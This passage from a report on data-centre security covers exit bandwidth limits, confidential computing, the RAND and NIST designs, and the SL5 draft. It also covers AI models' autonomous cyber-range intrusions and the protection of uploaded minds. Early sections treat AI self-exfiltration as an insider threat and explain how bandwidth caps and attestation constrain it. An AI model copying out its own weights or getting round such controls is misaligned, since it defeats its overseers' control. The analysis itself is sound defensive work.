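|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 25 years |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

Thiergart and colleagues make such a limit central to the SL5 draft. It would apply to Weight Enclaves, the parts of the network whose machines can read the protected weights. Hardware would enforce it, so an intruder who controlled all the software still couldn't raise it. The limit would also slow an AI model that tried to copy itself out, which the draft treats as a form of insider threat.

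How tightly a site can limit its outgoing bandwidth depends on how much useful data has to leave. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6,000 bytes, so a 1 Mbit/s link could carry about 21 answers a second, or 1.8 million a day, which would be plenty for a research laboratory. A public service that gives 100 million such answers a day would need about 56 Mbit/s. At that rate a thief could copy out a terabyte in 40 hours, so the operator would have to rely much more on noticing the theft.

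Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within a limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, though the draft doesn't yet set that limit. The operator can remove the model's working notes from its answers, or send out summaries instead of full results. A powerful model could also write only the plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model outside the enclave to carry it out.

A thief could also compress the file to a quarter of its size, which might make the model somewhat less capable but would cut the time needed to send it out at 1 Mbit/s from 93 days to 23. If three enclaves hold the same weights, a thief with access to all of them could take a different third from each and have the whole file in a month. The operator therefore has to limit the combined traffic through all the exits.

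Exit limits don't protect small secrets. At 1 Mbit/s, a ten-page description of a new training method takes a quarter of a second to transmit, and an encryption key takes far less. Exit limits don't prevent distillation either, because the attacker collects answers that the operator meant to send.

### Protecting data and software inside the machines

Encryption protects stored files and data in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the server and the data centre's staff can't read, and it encrypts the results before releasing them.

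Today's AI chips don't fully meet the SL5 draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and check their code, and chipmakers' security designs generally don't cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an intruder could combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. A chip could block any sequence that the operator hasn't approved, but designing such features into hardware takes years. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

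A chip can also use a hardware root of trust, a component with a built-in key, to verify each piece of software as the machine starts, beginning with the firmware. In a process called remote attestation, the machine can then sign a record of what it is running, which another machine can check before sending it any secrets. A valid signature shows who approved the software but not whether it is safe, so a hacker who gained control of a supplier's signing system could still get malicious updates accepted.

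Under the SL5 draft, Weight Enclaves would run only software that staff had tested and signed. Researchers usually write and run code interactively, but they could not do so there. They would test most new ideas outside the enclaves, on machines that can't read the weights, and the extra steps would probably slow their work.

### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND combines several of these defences in a design for inference data centres, which run finished models and don't train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and restricts traffic with data diodes. Data that has to cross between parts follows rules that the designers have checked by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. They would use similar methods on the most critical components and leave out every feature the site doesn't need, so that there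 is less to check and attack.

Such a proof can rule out mistakes that ordinary testing would miss, but it covers only what the designers put in the specification. If they left out the radio signals that a cable gives off, a spy could still pick up those signals even though the component had passed every check.

The design requires limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that this will make it unsuitable for general use. It would not suit an assistant that browses the web and sends email, or a company that changes its software every week. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design's stated aims are to keep models and data secret and unaltered. An emergency service would also need the system to keep working after an attack, so it would probably want a second site.

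RAND believes that organisations could build such a data centre now with proven technology and urges them to start on detailed designs and prototypes. Prototypes matter because parts that work well separately may be too slow or awkward to use together.

### NIST's draft guidance

Guo and Tomlinson's analysis is the initial public draft of NIST SP 800-239, which was released on 27 July 2026 and open for comment until 25 September. Private companies don't have to follow the draft, which NIST intends as groundwork for later security guidelines. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a final version could still end up in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

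The draft also covers shared machines, where a tenant may find fragments of the previous tenant's data if a chip's memory isn't properly cleared between jobs. The tenant, the model's owner and the building's operator each have something to protect from the other two. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, because agents can act on their own with access the operator has given them.

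Their main recommendations are to:

- watch the AI gateway, the system that receives customers' requests, and log both the requests and the answers;
- check every user, device and program each time it asks for access, even if it is already inside the network;
- use hardware roots of trust and confidential computing;
- require a person to approve critical actions, such as releasing a new model to customers;
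- design security and ways of testing it into the data centre from the start.

The advice is sensible, but it is hard to check whether a site follows it. For instance, the draft mentions that high-security sites can limit the speed of their outbound connections but gives no figure. The recommendation on logging understates the risk, because a complete record of customers' questions would itself be worth stealing.

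The draft leaves power and cooling controls to a separate project, although an attack on those controls could stop everything the draft covers. NIST (2026) gave these systems their own sessions at a workshop the week before the draft came out. The programme also included a RAND standard for Security Level 3, a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the SL5 draft. Companies may soon have several overlapping standards to choose from.

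### SL5's rules and training across several sites

The SL5 draft is much stricter than NIST's. The network that holds protected models would have no outside connections, so it could not serve the public. The draft is meant mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. At that stage, a model's work inside the company may be worth more than selling access to it.

The network could extend to several buildings. Traffic between them would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic. But each Weight Enclave would have to fit inside one facility, and the draft bans direct network connections between enclaves. If a transfer were too large for the exit limit, staff would have to carry the data on an encrypted drive.

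Limiting a site's exit to 1 Mbit/s would make it very difficult to train one model across several sites. The chips have to share updates, which can be as large as the model. A one-terabyte update would take three months to pass through the exit. A courier who drove it to another site in four hours would average 556 Mbit/s, but no courier can make a delivery every few seconds. With one delivery a day, a five-month training run would have only about 150 exchanges.

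Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. They speculate, for example, that daily deliveries might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. Microsoft, by contrast, links its data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together almost in real time, as Guo and Tomlinson describe.

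The draft leaves open whether encryption could make long-distance links safe enough against the most capable states. If it can't, a company that follows SL5 may have to put all its training chips in one place. A single very large site is easier to find and to disable in one attack.

### When the attacker is an AI

Skilled hacking has become much easier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

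By December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range represents a company that does sensitive research and has separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The models had to gain control of the research systems, and they did so without human help by testing ideas, combining what they learned and building their own tools.

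Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A model that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in 12 runs out of 12, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. But at $168 an attempt, an attacker could easily afford to try again.

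The conditions were easier than at a well-run company in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that nobody was defending the network, although automatic protection was running on its computers. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start, though they had no login details.

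That mistake is a good argument for physical separation, because even specialists building a secure network left a gap in its settings, and a data diode would not have depended on those settings. The test is weaker evidence about a site like RAND's, since the models had a network route to the computers they attacked.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. However, he thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own. He also expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027. Users could remove any safeguards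 from those models, so OpenAI's safeguards may not provide protection for long.

Haigh advises organisations to patch security flaws within hours. That is hard at an isolated site, where staff have to test each update and carry it in. A site with fixed software has to stay secure despite known flaws until the next update, which is one reason to keep its software as small as RAND proposes.

### What the network still reveals about location

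Removing outside connections protects a site from both hackers and geolocation. If the site has no internet connection, a searcher can't ping its IP address and time the reply to estimate its location. Turning off suppliers' remote access also helps, because a machine that contacts its maker for updates reveals an IP address and lets the maker time the connection.

Limiting the bandwidth of a site's outgoing connection does little to hide its location. A 64-byte reply takes about half a millisecond to pass through a 1 Mbit/s link, which adds only about 50 km to the radius of the circle around a landmark in which the site could lie. Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it took to arrive.

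Remote attestation can make a chip easier to locate, because it produces signed replies like those proposed for export checks. An operator can reduce this risk by letting only trusted machines request a signature.

Relays and content delivery networks can hide a server's IP address from its customers, but they must still forward customers' requests, including malicious ones. An operator that needs both secrecy and security can put the relay in another city, with strict checks between it and the model. An observer may still discover even an isolated site's connections to other buildings from a network company's cable records or by patiently following couriers.

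## What would change if the servers ran uploaded minds?

When a data centre loses files, their owner can often restore them from a copy or claim compensation, but neither remedy would be enough if some of the files were people. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind, often called an uploaded mind, on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on hardware that let it behave essentially as the original brain did. No human emulation exists, and researchers have not yet faithfully emulated even a roundworm.

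### How far the science has come

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a good imitation with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would work by the same internal processes as the writer's brain, so it would either remember the event or know that it didn't.

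By one estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole adult fruit fly brains, which have about 140,000 neurons each, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging one would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the software's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion.

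A wiring map would not be enough to run an uploaded mind, because it shows little about how strongly neurons affect one another or how their connections change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, points out that most demonstrations keep the connections fixed. A mind run that way could not form lasting memories. The largest simulation so far had 86 billion simplified neurons and ran at about 1/120 of real-time speed on 14,000 chips. It was not based on a detailed map of any human brain.

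Detailed scanning also destroys the brain, since researchers have to preserve it and cut it into thin slices. The first upload of a person would therefore leave no living original, but the upload could later be copied while the first version kept running.

### What a thief or a host could do

Sandberg examined the dangers in "Ethics of Brain Emulations" (2014). In a passage quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), he warns that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulated person, or copy them without their knowledge.

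Stealing a copy of a mind could amount to abduction, because someone with the same memories would wake up on the thief's machine. The original would carry on as before, so nobody would report a person missing.

The host, meaning whoever runs the computers, would have the same power without stealing anything. It could pause a resident for a year, who would notice only on seeing the date. It could also alter the resident. The 2026 memo notes that common drugs and small genetic differences already affect memory and emotion, so a host might change someone's personality by adjusting a few settings in the model.

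Rerunning a mind would make interrogation much more effective. Suppose a captor wants a password and each attempt to trick the victim has an independent 1% chance of working. After every failure, the captor restores the victim to their state before the attempt. The captor has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts, and the victim remembers at most one attempt.

An uploaded mind would at least be harder to smuggle out than an AI model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a fairly simple emulation would take up 8,000 terabytes. Copying that over a 10 Gbit/s connection would take 74 days, compared with 13 minutes for a one-terabyte model. A thief inside the building would need about 270 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

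All this assumes that an emulation would be conscious, which some philosophers doubt. Chomanski describes an argument by Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware. If so, running a stolen emulation would hurt nobody directly, but it could still reveal everything the person knew.

### Is deleting a copy killing?

The answer depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. Sandberg and Bostrom list personal identity as a separate and final test of success and leave it to philosophers. The table compares four common views, assuming that emulations are conscious. The last column covers a case where someone deletes a running mind and starts a backup made the day before.

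| What a person is | A stolen copy that runs | Deletion, then yesterday's backup |
|---|---|---|
| A living human organism | Someone new | One emulation ends and another begins, but no human organism dies |
| A chain of memories and character that cannot branch | Someone new, while the original continues | The person survives but loses a day |
| A chain of memories and character that can branch | As much a continuation of the earlier person as the one at home | The person survives but loses a day |
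| One unbroken stream of experience | Someone new | The person dies and a successor takes over |

The philosopher Derek Parfit took a position close to the third. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's psychology, even if it branches and neither branch is strictly the same person as the original.

On every view in the table, a stolen copy is someone who can suffer, so a data centre's operator doesn't have to settle the question of identity before guarding against theft. The question matters much more for deletion, because an operator who holds the second or third view might treat a nightly backup as adequate protection against death, while a resident who holds the fourth would see it as no protection.

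If the servers ran uploaded minds, defenders would also have to reconsider what to do about stolen copies. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* suggests giving uploads strong encryption, a way to be located remotely and a function that erases them if they are stolen. Erasing a stolen file before anyone runs it seems easy to justify. Once the copy has been awake for a month, erasing it may kill someone who wants to live, even though they remember agreeing to the arrangement.

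It isn't always clear what counts as running a mind. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* starts with captors who torture a living man and then restore him as though nothing had happened. In a second version, they torture a simulation of his brain instead. In a third, a computer stores every step of that simulation and later loads the steps into memory one by one, without calculating anything. In a fourth, the stored steps are encrypted. The paper finds no clear line between torture and harmless copying of data, but a law against rerunning people would have to draw one.

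### Would the site be conspicuous?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed at several levels of detail. At level 4, the model tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each connection. At level 5, it also tracks voltages, currents and chemical concentrations in small compartments of each neuron. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most experts expected emulation to need a level between 4 and 6.

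According to the memo, an H100 can run a brain simulation at 67 trillion operations a second. This is lower than the peak speed behind the usual H100-equivalent, because brain simulation can't use the parts of the chip that reach that peak. Each chip also has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and the whole mind has to fit in the chips' combined memory. To convert the roadmap's estimates into H100s, the table divides its compute and memory figures by these two limits, then allows 1.53 kW per chip for the larger of the two chip counts.

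| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^18 | 10^22 |
| Memory | 8,000 terabytes | 10,000 terabytes |
| H100s needed for the calculations | 15,000 | 149 million |
| H100s needed for the memory | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| Power | 153 MW | 228,000 MW |

A level 4 mind would need a site as large as the biggest clusters that treaty researchers worry about, well above the 10 MW or so at which an unconcealed site becomes easier to find. A level 5 mind could not run in real time anywhere, because it would need nearly four times the 40 million H100-equivalents that the memo expects the world to have at the end of 2026.

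Newer estimates fall between these. The memo cites a model from Zanichelli and colleagues that tracks voltages in five compartments per neuron and needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. This is about 700 times fewer than level 5, mostly because the roadmap assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron. The memo estimates that each mind would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 15 to 61 MW, if the simulation updates connections only when they are active and stores its data in less memory. Its author calculated the figures with help from Anthropic's model Claude and describes them as rough.

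By any of these estimates, running even one person in real time would require an industrial site. But a state might hide a site at the lower end of the range, and the sites will shrink. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year and memory keeps pace, a level 4 mind would need less than 10 MW after about six years, and a level 5 mind after about 21.

Storing a mind is much easier to hide than running one. The 270 drives would fit in a single rack and use about 3 kW, no more than a large oven. But they would be too slow for running the mind at any useful speed. Reading all of them once, at 250 megabytes a second each, would take about 33 hours. A level 4 model updates 1,000 times for every second of experience, so if each update needed all the data, one second of experience would take nearly four years. A thief could therefore keep a stolen mind in a cupboard until the computers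 needed to run it were small enough to hide too.

### Why fast minds would live close together

A mind in software need not run at human speed. To someone running 1,000 times faster than a human, a 10-millisecond round trip would feel like 10 seconds. People usually pause for about 0.2 seconds between turns in conversation. The table shows how far apart two people could be if network delay added no more than 0.2 seconds as they experience it, given that fibre allows at most 100 km of distance per millisecond of round trip.

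| Speed compared with a human | Round trip that feels like 0.2 seconds | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ms | 20,000 km |
| 5 | 40 ms | 4,000 km |
| 1,000 | 0.2 ms | 20 km |

An uploaded mind running at human speed could chat with anyone on Earth. If it ran 1,000 times faster, it would experience a wait of more than three minutes for a reply from the other side of the world, so friends would have to live in the same city to chat easily.

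Such speeds are a long way off. By the memo's calculations, today's chips and connections could run an emulation at no more than about five times human speed. The emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and all the chips have to synchronise before the next step. At 1,000 times human speed, each step would last 0.1 microseconds, in which light travels 20 metres through fibre, so the machine would have to be far more compact than a hall full of H100s.

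If fast minds become possible, they would want to live close together, which would make the data centres that house them valuable targets. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* suggests that uploads might all live in a few giant cities. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* objects that a few large bombs could then kill the whole population. Amazon's customers in the Gulf could move their computing to another continent and accept slightly slower service, but fast minds that moved would lose touch with their neighbours, because the delay would seem much longer to them.

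Conversation could also reveal where a fast mind is. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal. A message could travel 25,000 km and back in that time, so a prompt answer from a mind running at human speed doesn't reveal its location. At 1,000 times human speed, the reaction takes a quarter of a millisecond. If a correspondent asks something unpredictable and gets a thoughtful answer within one millisecond, whoever answered must be within 100 km. An uploaded mind that wanted privacy could wait before replying.

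A captive could not use the same timing method to find their own location. It works for an outside correspondent because the server's owner can't touch the correspondent's clock. But the owner controls the captive's clock, and can pause the captive when a message leaves and resume them when the reply arrives, so that a computer on another continent seems to be nearby.

### A refuge or a prison

Keeping a data centre's address secret hides its host from police, journalists and relatives as well as from attackers. This matters less for ordinary data, because the host and the customer both want the files kept safe. But a host that profits from copying the uploaded minds it runs is working against their interests, and they may be unable to tell anyone.

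Chomanski explains the problem using the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another if they need something in order to flourish, can get it only from that other person, and the other is free to refuse. An emulated person needs electricity, memory, a simulated body and simulated surroundings, and may have to get all of them from one host. Sandberg and Bostrom say that people would probably find a crude simulated environment confining. Chomanski compares an emulated person's position to that of a small child, except that it could last for an entire adult life.

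People become less vulnerable in this sense when they have several independent providers or when rules limit a provider's freedom to refuse. Secrecy weakens both protections, because other providers can't offer services to residents they don't know about and officials can't enforce rules at a site they can't find.

Chomanski expects secret sites to be difficult to run because they would need many staff and a lot of equipment, and suggests that outsiders might find them by monitoring energy use. The power estimates support this for now, but energy monitoring will be a weaker safeguard once a mind needs no more electricity than a supermarket.

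### Backups, keys and inspectors

Backups in distant places are the simplest protection against bombs and fires. A backup doesn't take part in conversations, so it can be on another continent even if the running mind can't. But it has to be recent, because a mind running at 1,000 times human speed could lose 2.7 years of experience if it were backed up only once a day. To lose no more than one subjective day, the host would have to save the mind every 86 seconds. If the mind took up 8,000 terabytes, the host could realistically send only the changes each time.

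Each backup is also another person a thief could abduct. The split key described earlier would help. For example, the resident and two outside trustees could each hold a share, with any two shares unlocking the backup. If the host paused or deleted the resident, the trustees could still revive them elsewhere. But the trustees could also run a copy without permission, so the resident has to choose people who are unlikely to conspire.

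Sandberg proposed that emulated people should have strict privacy, and should either own the hardware they run on or have it legally protected, since it is in a sense their body. He also suggested tamper-resistant machines and encrypted simulation, in which the computer runs a mind that its operator can't read. Computing on encrypted data is still far too slow to run a brain, so in practice emulated people would have to rely on protected areas inside chips.

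A tamper-resistant chip could also limit reruns. It would number the resident's incoming messages in ascending order and sign each numbered message. The resident's software would stop unless it received the next signature in the sequence, so a host that restored an earlier state could not feed the resident different messages. This would also stop a rescuer from starting an old backup after a disaster. Somebody would need the authority to make an exception, and a captor would try to obtain or fake that authority. Cryptographic keys also cannot prevent the host from switching off the power.

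These technical protections work only if defenders can keep computers secure. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that much of the case for emulation also depends on this. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe, and favour developing it openly, if owners can keep control of their processors. If processors are easy to steal, they think emulation could destabilise world politics and that openness might make matters worse. They leaned towards the view that owners could keep control. That is harder to believe now that AI models have succeeded against AISI's hardened network, although the test had no human defenders.

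Independent inspection could catch abuse that locks and keys don't prevent, but Chomanski doubts that a single official body would do it well, because officials can also be selfish or ignorant. He cites studies in which child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He would rather let emulated people earn money, pay competing agencies to protect them and move if an agency fails them. Since emulated animals could not sign contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

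The right to leave gives less protection to someone who can be copied. A host could release a resident but keep a duplicate, and the one who left might never know. A resident held in secret also can't choose an agency. Competition might improve conditions for residents the outside world knows about, but someone would still have to look for the others.

Interviews alone would not be enough to find captive minds, because a host could present a well-treated copy and hide another. An inspector could instead compare the site's computing with its declared population. At 20,000 chips per mind, a site with ten residents should need about 200,000 chips, and another 20,000 would be hard to explain. This check would be less reliable if the host also ran other work or ran a captive very slowly. The inspector would need to know the site's address, but it would not have to be public.
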